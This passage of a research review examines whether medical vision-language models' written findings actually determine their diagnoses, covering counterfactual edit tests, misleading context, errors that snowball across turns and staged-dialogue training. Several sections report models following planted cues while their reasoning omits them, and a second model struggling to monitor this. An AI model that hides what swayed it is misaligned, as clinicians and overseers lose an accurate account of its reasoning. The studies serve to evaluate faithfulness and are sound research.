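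Sometimes a model's answer was correct but did not follow from its written findings. InternVL3-8B correctly put one mammogram in category 0, which means that the radiologist needs more images, but its explanation described a normal breast, which belongs in category 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and answered category 1, which was marked wrong.

To find out whether the findings lead to the diagnosis, researchers have to change the findings and keep the image the same.

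### Changing one finding

Bhowal and Mahanta test this with a procedure called CoT-Mediate. They ran it on LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and MedGemma (4 billion), giving each model 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD. The main results come from the roughly 500 closed questions in each set, most of which are yes-or-no.

First, the model receives the image and writes its reasoning, then its answer. One of LLaVA-Med's chains of thought includes "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as changing "enlarged" to "normal in size", and leaves the rest alone. The detail can also be a side of the body, a location, a density, a severity, a diagnosis, or whether something is present.

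GPT-4o-mini also gives the answer implied by the edited text alone. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, the implied answer changes from "yes" to "no". A question is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the model's answer with the unedited text.

They then give the edited text back to the model in two ways. In the first, the prompt contains the image, the question and the edited text under the label "Evidence:", with an instruction to base the answer only on that text. In the second, they put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would be, with no sign that it came from anyone else, and the model writes the answer from there.

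An answer counts as mediated if it changes to the implied answer, decoupled if it stays the same, and incoherent if it does neither. The score is

mediation score = mediated answers / eligible answers

For LLaVA-Med, this rate is 154/463 (33.3%) when the edited text is given as evidence and 352/479 (73.5%) when it appears as the model's own preceding words. The counts here and in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

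| Model | Edited text returned as | Mediated | Decoupled | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Evidence | 154 of 463 (33.3%) | 295 (63.7%) | 14 (3.0%) |
| LLaVA-Med | Its own words | 352 of 479 (73.5%) | 114 (23.8%) | 13 (2.7%) |
| MedGemma | Evidence | 217 of 388 (55.9%) | 171 (44.1%) | 0 |
| MedGemma | Its own words | 250 of 406 (61.6%) | 156 (38.4%) | 0 |

The same LLaVA-Med weights therefore look mostly decoupled in one test and mostly mediated in the other. On the 460 questions eligible for both tests, 190 answers followed the edit only when it was presented as the model's own words, and 7 only when it was presented as evidence. For MedGemma, the split was much closer, at 42 to 24. The test using the model's own words is closer to how a model reasons, so these models' diagnoses probably depend on their written findings more than a test with labelled evidence would suggest.

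Of the 27 cases in the incoherent category, 24 are questions such as whether an abnormality is bright or dark, but the scoring program could only process "yes" or "no", so little can be learned from this category. On a real yes-or-no question, an answer that changes can only change to the implied answer. A model that answered at random would therefore score about 50%, which makes 61.6% less impressive.

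In the paraphrase control, GPT-4o-mini reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical fact, and only 0.5% to 3.3% of answers changed, depending on the model and how the text was returned to it. Rewording therefore doesn't explain the larger changes, which come from the edited detail.

### Removing the image or the instruction

The researchers also replaced the image with a grey rectangle while supplying the edited text as evidence. MedGemma then changed 68.3% of its answers, compared with 55.9% when it had the real image. The image had evidently kept some answers from following the false text. For LLaVA-Med, the share rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%. (The first figure is higher than its mediation score because it includes incoherent answers.)

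Bhowal and Mahanta interpret the smaller rise as a sign that LLaVA-Med's answers keep more of the visual information. The opposite seems more likely, since removing something that matters should make a difference. With no image and an instruction to use only the text, LLaVA-Med still kept about 61% of its answers after the edit. Neither the image nor the edited finding can explain the unchanged answers, so they probably came from the wording of the question or a default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med on chest X-rays, every answer it gave was "yes".

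An answer that is decoupled from the written findings might not depend on the image either.

Another control removed the instruction to rely on the text. This made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but the share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. About a sixth of MedGemma's changes in the evidence test were therefore due to the instruction. The test with the model's own words contains no such instruction, so it doesn't have this problem.

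### Left, right and findings that give away the answer

The models followed some kinds of edit much more than others. These are the mediation scores for five of them:

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med, evidence | LLaVA-Med, own words | MedGemma, evidence | MedGemma, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Location | 28.6% | 54.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
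| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Left-right edits had very little effect on LLaVA-Med. Even when the edited text was presented as the model's own words, only 5 of 29 answers followed the edit. A doctor could read "left lung" in the findings while the model's answer still referred to the right one, and confusing the two sides can lead to treatment in the wrong place. MedGemma followed edits to density and location even less often than left-right edits when the text was presented as its own words, so the paper isn't quite right to describe left-right edits as the least followed in both models under both tests. Most of these rates are based on 17 to 63 questions, so the exact order is uncertain.

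The high scores for presence and absence are less informative than they look. If the question is "Is there a mass?" and the text reads "there is no mass", the model only has to repeat what it has just read. Presence and absence edits make up 285 of the 479 eligible questions for LLaVA-Med in the own-words test. Without them, its score falls from 73.5% to about 55%, and MedGemma's falls from 61.6% to about 52%. Going from a list of retinal lesions to a grade takes more inference, and neither model had to do anything similar.

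A stated answer can make a large difference to a model's accuracy, as an experiment on everyday photographs shows. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) took 50 questions with misleading hints and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the reasoning it had written for the same questions without the hints. The model then got 30 right, compared with 3 when it was given the reasoning it had written under the hints. It got 38 right when given only its answer from the version without hints, but 1 right when given the reasoning from that version with the answer removed.

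In that experiment, the model followed the conclusion in the text and got almost nothing from the rest. The shortened reasoning was mostly generic, so a description with more visual detail might have helped. Still, a test of mediation is more convincing when the edited finding doesn't already contain the answer. S-Chain reached 99% accuracy with doctors' notes, but those notes may also have contained the answer.

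### A finding labelled as the model's own

Bhowal and Mahanta also kept the edited text identical and changed only the label in front of it, this time without the instruction to rely on the text.

| Label | LLaVA-Med followed the edit | MedGemma followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence:" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note:" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note:" | 24.0% | 42.5% |
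| "Your own earlier finding:" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-Med followed an edited finding less than half as often when it was labelled as the model's own earlier finding. Yet it followed the same edits 73.5% of the time when they replaced its actual reasoning. MedGemma treated a finding labelled as its own like any other evidence, but followed findings attributed to a student slightly less often than those attributed to a senior radiologist.

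Some programs keep the model's earlier messages in the conversation, while others summarise them in a new prompt with words such as "you previously found". For a model like LLaVA-Med, summarising could greatly weaken the link between the findings and the diagnosis, and change how many errors pass from one turn to the next.

The paper suggests that LLaVA-Med examines a claim more closely when told the claim is its own. If so, it should reject false findings and keep true ones. But the paper applies the labels only to edited findings, so the model may give less weight to anything that follows a label. Repeating the test with the unedited findings would separate the two explanations.

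### Edited reasoning and ordinary reasoning

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) distrust editing tests altogether. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they argue that edited reasoning is unlike anything the model would have written, and that the reasoning and the answer could both come from a hidden third factor.

If the answer changes when only the written findings are edited, the edit caused the change, not a hidden factor. But when the text is unedited, a hidden factor could still produce both the findings and the answer. For example, a model might recognise an enlarged heart as soon as it processes the X-ray, and that recognition could lead it both to write the sentence about the heart and to answer "yes". The model would then have answered "yes" without writing the sentence, even though editing the sentence might change its answer.

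CoT-Mediate's results suggest that this is common. LLaVA-Med gave the same answer from the image and question alone as it did with its unedited reasoning in the prompt on 89.5% of the eligible questions. MedGemma did so on 82.0%. On most questions, the written findings affected the answer only after someone edited them.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 18 general models answering maths and science questions with pictures. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give each answer. The models often favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps, and the later steps mostly made them more confident in it. Models trained to reason at length were better at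 correcting early mistakes. On maths problems, their accuracy rose steadily as more of the reasoning was included.

Those chains of thought were much longer than CoT-Mediate's, which averaged 11 words per closed question for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. In a longer chain, the same finding may come up several times, and an edit to one mention would leave the others unchanged. CoT-Mediate's results also cover only two small models and one dataset of about 315 images. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the edits and the implied answers, and no clinician checked them. If it was wrong about what an edit implied, the tested model would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

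Both tests also differ somewhat from a staged dialogue. When the edited text is presented as the model's own words, the model answers immediately after it, whereas in a staged dialogue the user asks another question first. Editing the second turn of a retinal conversation and letting the model write the third would be a more direct test.

### Following false findings

Bhowal and Mahanta argue that when mediation is strong, the reasoning a reader sees is what produced the answer. But that reasoning can still be false. For example, if a model with perfect mediation invents a haemorrhage, it will always diagnose moderate retinopathy as a result.

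When MedGemma received the edited text as evidence, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. It changed 172 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 46 wrong ones. LLaVA-Med followed the edits less often, and its accuracy fell less, from 57.9% to 52.0%. Following the written findings closely therefore makes a model more accurate only if those findings are usually right. CoT-Mediate includes a step for checking whether the original findings are visible in the image, but these experiments omitted it, so the scores don't measure grounding.

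Larger models follow false text too. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 240 chest X-rays. Each model chose one of 12 labels, first from the X-ray alone and then with extra material. One kind of extra material was a preliminary note that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different finding.

On average, the models abandoned 78.1% of their right answers after reading the false note, and 85.3% of those changes were to the finding it suggested. An arrow pointing to the wrong place on the image made the models abandon 61.7% of their right answers, but only 16.5% of the new answers matched the finding the researchers had in mind. An arrow is a vaguer suggestion than a sentence, so this doesn't prove that models trust text more than images in general.

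The models also did poorly from the X-ray alone. They got between 8.3% and 35.8% right, where guessing would get about 8%, so some of the right answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 switched answers less often when the prompt mentioned possible conflicts.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Given the X-ray and the matching text from the patient's record, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Replacing the text with that of a patient with the opposite label lowered its accuracy to 18%, while replacing only the X-ray in the same way lowered it only to 82%. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% with the wrong text and to 72% with the wrong X-ray.

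Relying on the record may be reasonable. GPT-5 got 67% right from the X-ray alone and 83% from the text alone. If the errors are independent, the text is right and the X-ray reading wrong in 0.83 × 0.33, or about 27%, of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.17 × 0.67, or about 11%. When the two disagree, a model that follows the text would therefore be right about 71% of the time. The experiment made the text wrong every time, but the model had no access to that information.

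This defence doesn't apply to findings the model wrote itself. A radiologist's report adds information from someone who can read the X-ray better than the model. The model's own findings come from the same image it can still use, so when the two conflict, it has no reason to trust the text over the image. The experiments on patient records and preliminary notes therefore can't measure how often a model follows its own mistakes, but they do show that a false finding in the context can override the model's correct reading of an image.

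### Whether models mention what swayed them

If a planted cue, such as a hint at a wrong answer, changes a model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the reasoning misleads readers about how the model reached its answer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues planted cues in questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a suggested answer, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues that swayed them far more often than other models did, but even they mentioned image cues less often than text cues. Some chains of thought reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other, so a careful reader could at least notice that the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

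Omissions in the written reasoning are harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability and needs separate checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They studied text-only models whose answers had changed because of a hint. In at least 80% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Yet when they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. This means the hint had affected the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it.

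The same thing could happen in a staged dialogue. If a patient's record mentions diabetes, a model might write "microaneurysms" because of that word and then correctly derive a grade from its own finding. The finding would still mediate the grade, but a doctor reading it wouldn't know it came from the record.

Mentioning a cue doesn't stop a model from following it either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 questions about coloured shapes that it answered correctly without cues. They first added marks to the image that favoured a wrong answer, then added a sentence favouring the same answer.

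| | Marks in the image | Marks and a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Chose it without mentioning any cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Counting only the silent failures would suggest an improvement, from 80% to 12%, even though the model made more mistakes. Of the 49 explanations that led to the wrong answer with both cues, 35 mentioned only the sentence and 3 mentioned only the marks. Adding a second cue makes the suggestion stronger as well as easier to mention, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it.

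The pattern varied between models. On the same kind of question, three of the four models with downloadable weights made more errors but fewer silent errors when the sentence was added, and the fourth didn't. Among newer commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions in one set of picture comparisons and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 questions about the coloured shapes and mentioned them every time. None of the images were medical.

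Longer reasoning can make a hint's influence harder to detect. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues had a second model read chains of thought and judge whether the answer came mainly from the image or the text. Judging was harder when the chains of thought came from models trained to reason at length, because these models worked the misleading hint into a fluent argument that seemed to be about the image.

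Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to help with this. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* also measured the correlation between whether a model mentioned an object and how much removing that object affected its answer. Across eight models, the correlation averaged 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets when the reasoning came first, and 0.30 and 0.26 when the explanation came after the answer. A model that has already answered can pick out the objects that support its choice, while one that reasons first may list several that don't affect the answer.

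Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a prompt closer to a staged dialogue, which asked the model to give the visual evidence first and mention any cues. On 40 of the coloured-shape questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the suggested wrong answer 39 times, as often as before. On 65 questions about everyday photographs, the same prompt raised the share of wrong answers that followed the cue from 83.1% to 95.4%.

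## Do separate turns help more than one prompt?

Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence before its answer in the same reply. A staged dialogue puts the evidence and the answer in separate replies, with a new question in between. It therefore combines writing the findings before the diagnosis, which a single prompt can also request, with splitting the work into turns.

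Splitting the prompt into turns changes less for the model than it seems to, because software joins the turns into one sequence and the diagnosis comes after the findings either way. The turns add the text of the extra questions and markers that show who is speaking. They also keep later questions out of the context until the model has answered the earlier ones. The model stops after each answer, so a doctor could correct a misplaced box before the model describes what is in it. That may be the best reason to use turns in a clinic, but a benchmark with a fixed list of questions doesn't test it.

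### The same questions in three formats

*DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared three formats for asking multiple-choice questions about 487 medical images, including scans, X-rays and microscope slides. The questions covered the type of image, the body part, the organ, the lesion and the diagnosis. In the independent format, the model answered each question without any record of the others. In the multi-turn format, the earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. In the joint format, the model received four of the questions at once (all but the body part) and replied with four letters.

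These are the shares of correct diagnoses for the five models in the comparison, all released between November 2024 and March 2025:

| Model | Independent | Successive turns | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| Grok-3 | 33% | 18% | 35% |

Separate turns lowered Gemini's score by 13 points and Grok's by 15, but made little or no difference to the other three models. With 487 images, the standard error of the difference between two formats is about three points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. The drops for Gemini and Grok are far too large to be chance, but the other changes could be.

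Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of a dialogue and pass errors from one turn to the next. The scores for the separate steps make it possible to check the second part of this. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from the independent format to successive turns:

| Model | Image type | Body part | Organ | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
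| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −8 | −12 | −15 | −13 | −13 |
| Grok-3 | 0 | −28 | −19 | −18 | −15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −14 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Errors passed down the conversation don't seem to be the main problem. Gemini lost 8 points on the first question and Qwen lost 14, before either had an earlier answer to mislead it. Qwen's losses didn't build up after that, since it did as well as usual on every other question. Grok answered the first question correctly 99% of the time but lost 28 points on what was apparently the second, when it had almost no earlier mistakes to build on.

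Much of the loss probably came from how the test was run and scored. The published multi-turn prompt mentions attaching the image only in the first turn, and a model that couldn't see it in later turns would have to guess. The scoring also counts a reply as wrong if a second model can't extract an option from it. If the questions have four options, as in the published example, guessing would score about 25%. Grok scored 18% on diagnosis, which suggests unusable replies or a systematic mistake rather than ordinary misreading.

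Newer models also differ in how they respond to conversation. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested models on 333 text-only cases, comparing diagnosis from a full set of intake notes in one prompt with diagnosis by questioning the patient. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 8.7 points higher. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% with the notes to 29.4% in conversation, and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%. The models had to decide what to ask the patient, so a low score may mean that a model never obtained the evidence. A staged dialogue about an image avoids this problem because the model has the image from the start.

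### Hints from the later questions

The joint prompt did best for all five models, but it has an unfair advantage because a model can read the options for later questions before it answers the earlier ones. For example, if the possible lesions include a pancreatic pseudocyst and a splenic infarct, the organ is unlikely to be the lung.

The scores fit this explanation. Compared with independent questions, the joint prompt raised accuracy on the organ question by 6 to 17 points, with Claude rising from 53% to 70%. Accuracy on the diagnosis rose by only 1 to 7 points. The diagnosis question comes last, so no later question can reveal its answer, though the lesion options could still have helped the models answer it.

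Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the hints in the joint prompt by offering eight options instead of four for the lesion and the diagnosis. Guessing would then score 12.5% on average instead of 25%, so the joint prompt's real advantage in diagnosis may be larger than it looks. That depends on the extra options being plausible, because a model that has identified the organ can rule out options that belong to a different one.

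The joint format is also the benchmark's closest equivalent to a staged diagnosis in a single reply, since the model writes a letter for the lesion before one for the diagnosis. But no format in this comparison has the model draw a box or describe anything in its own words. The results therefore apply only to chains of multiple-choice answers, while the turns in FundusExpert's dialogues contain much more for a diagnosis to build on.

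### A right diagnosis after a wrong lesion

In another part of the benchmark, 12 of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored higher on diagnosis than on questions about lesions. The researchers call this "overdiagnosis without understanding". Their evidence includes an erasure test, in which a model sees a CT image beside a copy from which software has removed a lesion, and has to say what type of lesion is missing. OpenAI's o3 got 19% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 16%, while guessing would get about 26%. But o3 got 52% of the CT diagnoses right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71%.

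The contrast between the erasure and diagnosis scores is weaker than it seems. They come from separate sets of questions, so they can't show that a model correctly diagnosed a scan whose lesion it had missed. Comparing two pictures is also a different skill from reading one. Scores worse than guessing suggest that the models misunderstood the task in some consistent way, perhaps by naming a lesion that was still there. On X-rays, Gemini showed the opposite pattern, identifying 48% of the erased lesions but getting only 25% of the diagnoses right, hardly better than guessing.

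The erasure test also doesn't require a diagnosis of the edited image. Gurram and colleagues erased the finding and then asked whether it was still present, which comes much closer to testing whether the answer depends on the image.

On the 487 images with a full set of questions, all five models did better on the lesion question than on the diagnosis question when they answered the questions independently. Some diagnoses must still have been right when the lesion answer was wrong, because a model can recognise a disease from the overall look of a scan or guess it. When that happens in a conversation, the correct diagnosis didn't depend on the lesion turn.

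This doesn't mean that later turns ignore earlier ones. GPT-4o got 45% of the lesions and 40% of the diagnoses right whether or not the earlier answers were in its context, so the history might seem to have had no effect. But suppose that, in conversation, its diagnosis was right 58% of the time after a correct lesion answer and 25% of the time after a wrong one. Its overall accuracy would be

0.45 × 0.58 + 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 0.40

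which is the same 40%. Correct findings would have helped about as much as false ones hurt, and the average would hide both effects.

Zhou and colleagues report only averages, which don't show whether the model used its answer about the lesion when it made the diagnosis. Testing this would require splitting the diagnoses by whether the lesion answer was right, both in the multi-turn format and when the questions were asked independently. The two answers will tend to be right together even without shared context, because a clear image makes both questions easier. Only a stronger link in the multi-turn format would show that the model used its earlier answer.

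*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, shows why that comparison matters. GPT-5's next reply was wrong 6.3% of the time after a correct reply and 38.6% of the time after a wrong one, or about six times as often. The other four models were wrong 1.9 to 4.2 times as often after a mistake. One error may cause the next, but some of the gap would appear anyway because some patients ask harder questions than others, and a model will get more of those wrong throughout the conversation.

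### How a false statement spreads through a conversation

A wrong answer can affect later turns because it becomes part of the text the model continues, and nothing in the context marks it as wrong. In most conversations a model learns from, the earlier statements are presumably true and the later ones agree with them, so agreeing with what came before is usually a good way to predict the next word.

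To measure the effect, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, planted the mistake themselves. They built 4,992 conversations about everyday photographs, each with six turns, and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. If the photograph shows a cat on a sofa, a conversation might go like this:

- Turns 1 and 2 ask ordinary questions, such as which animal is there and what colour the sofa is.
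- Turn 3 assumes something false, for instance by asking why the dog is lying down. A correct reply points out that there is no dog.
- Turn 4 refers back to the false object with a word like "it".
- Turn 5 asks the model to draw a conclusion from the false detail.
- Turn 6 tells the model to look closely at the image again.

GPT-5 graded whether each reply meant the same as a reference answer, and its grades correlated well with those of three human experts. The table shows the percentage of correct replies at each turn for seven of the models, and the percentage of conversations in which the replies at turns 3, 4 and 5 were all correct.

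| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3–5 all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 33 | 57 | 27 | 9 | 69 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51 | 27 | 33 | 9 | 3 | 47 | under 1 |
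| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61 | 32 | 2 | 1 | under 1 | 33 | 0 |

Qwen3-VL-32B is a good example of what Jiang and colleagues call snowballing. It rejected the false detail more than half the time when it first came up, but two turns later it gave a correct reply in only 9% of conversations. They measure the decline as the share of first-turn accuracy that is gone by turn 5:

fading = (accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 5) / accuracy at turn 1

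This is 84% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 27% for GPT-5 and about zero for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 show that a long conversation containing a falsehood doesn't have to ruin a model's answers.

The measure's name implies that the model uses the image less as the text builds up, but the questions also change from turn to turn. By turn 2, accuracy had already dropped by 19 to 30 points in all 11 models, probably in part because identifying colours and positions is harder than naming an object. The question at turn 5 repeats the false detail as a fact, so it would mislead even as the first question of a new conversation. Asking it without the history would show how much of the decline the history causes.

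As a check, Jiang and colleagues randomly removed turn 1 or turn 2, and the fall and recovery in accuracy moved one turn earlier. They take this as a sign that the effect is robust, but one would also expect it if the models' accuracy on each question depended mostly on the question's wording.

The last column of the table gives somewhat better evidence that the turns are connected. If GPT-5's mistakes at turns 3, 4 and 5 were unrelated, it would get all three right in about 0.47 × 0.52 × 0.49, or 12%, of conversations. It got all three right in 23%. Right answers cluster in the same conversations, as they would if accepting the falsehood at turn 3 led to later mistakes. Easy photographs could also produce some clustering.

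At turn 6, accuracy recovered in every model, and in most it ended higher than at the start. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text had suppressed the visual information without erasing it. This is encouraging for staged dialogues because it suggests that a doctor who doubts a finding could ask the model to check it again. However, an instruction to look again is also a hint that something was wrong, and every conversation in this test contained a falsehood. The test would need conversations without one to show whether the same instruction makes models abandon correct answers.

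*MM-Snowball* also differs from a staged diagnosis in the source of the error. Its falsehood comes from the user, and a model may accept it just to agree with the user. In a retinal dialogue, the model would be repeating its own misreading, and CoT-Mediate showed that LLaVA-Med treated a finding very differently depending on who appeared to have made it. The nearest medical equivalent to the user's falsehood is the opening request to describe the abnormal regions of a healthy eye.

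Early mistakes can also spread within a single reply, as they can across a conversation. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) examined 300 failed chains of thought from four models answering medical questions. When a chain went wrong early, the model had typically misidentified something basic, such as the organ, in its opening sentences, and every later step that relied on it was wrong too. The researchers chose the same number of failures from each part of the chain, so the sample doesn't show how common early mistakes are.

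### A remedy that bypasses the history

Jiang and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no further training. It has two parts. When the model is very unsure of the next word, the method mixes information from the visual tokens back into the model's internal values. It also computes the scores for the next word twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the image and the current question, and blends them:

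final scores = (1 − *α*) × scores with history + *α* × scores without history

The weight *α* depends on how much the image matters for the question. To set it, the method compares the model's predictions with and without the image, leaving out the conversation history both times. The more the predictions differ, the closer *α* gets to 1 and the less the history counts.

Jiang and colleagues reduced snowballing only very slightly, though they describe the reduction as large. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 8.60% to 9.15% at turn 4. At turn 5 it rose from 3.15% to 3.50%, a gain of 7 conversations out of 2,000. The biggest gain in either of the two models was about two points, for LLaVA at turn 6. Six other methods, most of them designed for single questions, did no better overall.

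One reason may be that the questions at turns 3 and 5 contain the falsehood, so dropping the history doesn't remove it. At turn 4, the model needs the history to identify what "it" refers to.

The method would have a more basic problem in a staged diagnosis. The last question asks for a diagnosis, and without the history the model would have only the image and that question, as in direct answering. If *α* were close to 1, the written findings would have almost no effect on the diagnosis, whether they were true or false, though a doctor could still read them. This would protect accuracy from false findings but weaken mediation.

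### Describing before diagnosing in one prompt

If most of the benefit comes from writing the findings first, a single prompt should provide it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, using 177 microscope images from a programme that checks the quality of medical laboratories: 78 blood smears, 50 urine samples and 49 images of parasites. An arrow marked the cell or organism to identify, so the models didn't have to find it.

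The tests used three prompts. One listed 20 possible answers, one asked what the image showed, and one asked the model to describe the size, shape, colour and internal structure before giving a diagnosis. The third prompt divides the diagnosis into stages without using separate turns. The tests were run through ordinary chat interfaces in the last three months of 2024.

| System | 20 options | Simple question | Describe, then diagnose |
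|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.7% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 54.8% | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Pro | 34.5% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% | 45.8% | 38.4% |
| Grok-2 | 28.8% | 41.2% | 31.6% |

According to these figures, describing the image first lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points compared with the simple question, much as chains of thought did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. But in the text of the same paper, the description raised accuracy on blood smears. Gemini's accuracy rises from 64.1% with the simple question to 72.4% with the description in the text, but falls to 53.8% in the table. ChatGPT's rises from 61.5% to 70.5% in the text, but falls to 46.2% in the table.

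The table is probably more accurate. No whole number of correct answers out of 78 gives 72.4%, but 42 out of 78 gives 53.8%, and the table's figures for the three kinds of image add up to its totals. But three of the five systems have exactly the same blood-smear score for the description prompt as for the list of 20 options, which could be a copying error. Until Yang and colleagues correct the paper, we can't tell from it whether describing a cell first helps.

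Their experiment with a real second turn is more useful. After the simple question, they asked each system to reconsider and look again at the details. Accuracy on urine samples rose in all five systems, by 2 to 12 points, with an average of 6 in the published table (7.6 in the text). It rose by about 3.6 points on blood smears and didn't change for parasites. These prompts contained no planted falsehood, so the gains suggest that a second look can correct some ordinary mistakes. But a gain of 6 points is only three of 50 images, and the researchers didn't repeat the original question to see how much the answers vary without a prompt to reconsider.

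### Why training on dialogues can still help

These results seem to conflict with the FundusExpert ablation, in which splitting the training dialogues into single turns lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 3.5 points. But the experiments tested different changes. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the questions without changing the models, while Liu and Song changed the format of the training data and tested every version on the same multiple-choice questions, with no staged dialogue at test time.

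A model could easily benefit from training on step-by-step dialogue but do worse when it has to diagnose over several turns. Learning to predict a diagnosis after a list of lesions may teach it which lesions go with which disease, and it keeps that knowledge when it later answers a direct question. But if it has rarely practised diagnosis over several turns, it may handle them badly. Practice in that format could remove the weakness, but neither experiment tests whether it does.

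Training on dialogues can also leave a model unprepared for its own mistakes. *MediRound* (2025) deals with a related task, in which a model outlines structures in a medical image over several rounds and each round can refer to an earlier outline. The earlier outlines are always correct in training, but in use the model relies on its own, so errors can accumulate. *MediRound* adds a step that judges and corrects an outline before the next round uses it. Staged diagnosis has the same gap, so a model could learn a lot from correct dialogues and still do worse when it has to rely on its own earlier answers.

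A larger training experiment on chest X-rays appears to favour sequence much more strongly. In *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided X-ray reading into eight stages, from checking the image quality to writing the report, with about 26 questions per case. They trained one model on the questions in order, with the earlier answers as context, and another on the same questions as independent items. The sequential model averaged 64.7 across a mixture of text, multiple-choice and bounding-box scores, compared with 52.9 for the other model. When trained on only 1% of the data, the sequential model still scored 60.0.

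Much of this gap may not come from clinical reasoning. One of the biggest gains, from 41.9 to 81.9, was on multiple-choice questions in the first stage, which has no earlier stage to build on. Both models trained for 5,000 steps. If each step covered the same number of items, but an item was a whole case for the sequential model and a single question for the other, the sequential model practised on about 26 times as many answers. The questions can also reveal findings, since asking how severe an effusion is implies that there is one. Guan and colleagues don't report whether the model's later answers changed when its earlier ones did.

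*TurnWise* (2026) tried to separate the value of turns from the value of extra data in general text models. It fine-tuned a model on additional conversations cut to different lengths. The score on a test of multi-turn ability rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with only the first turn of each conversation, and to 20.7 with the first two. Keeping four or eight turns added almost nothing. Most of the gain therefore came from single-turn data, though the second turn helped. These were ordinary chats, and a diagnosis that depends on three linked steps might benefit more from the later turns.

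### The comparison that nobody has run

To find out what turns contribute, researchers would need to train the same starting model on the same photographs, boxes, findings and diagnoses, and change only how they arrange them:

| Training format | What one example contains | What comes before the diagnosis |
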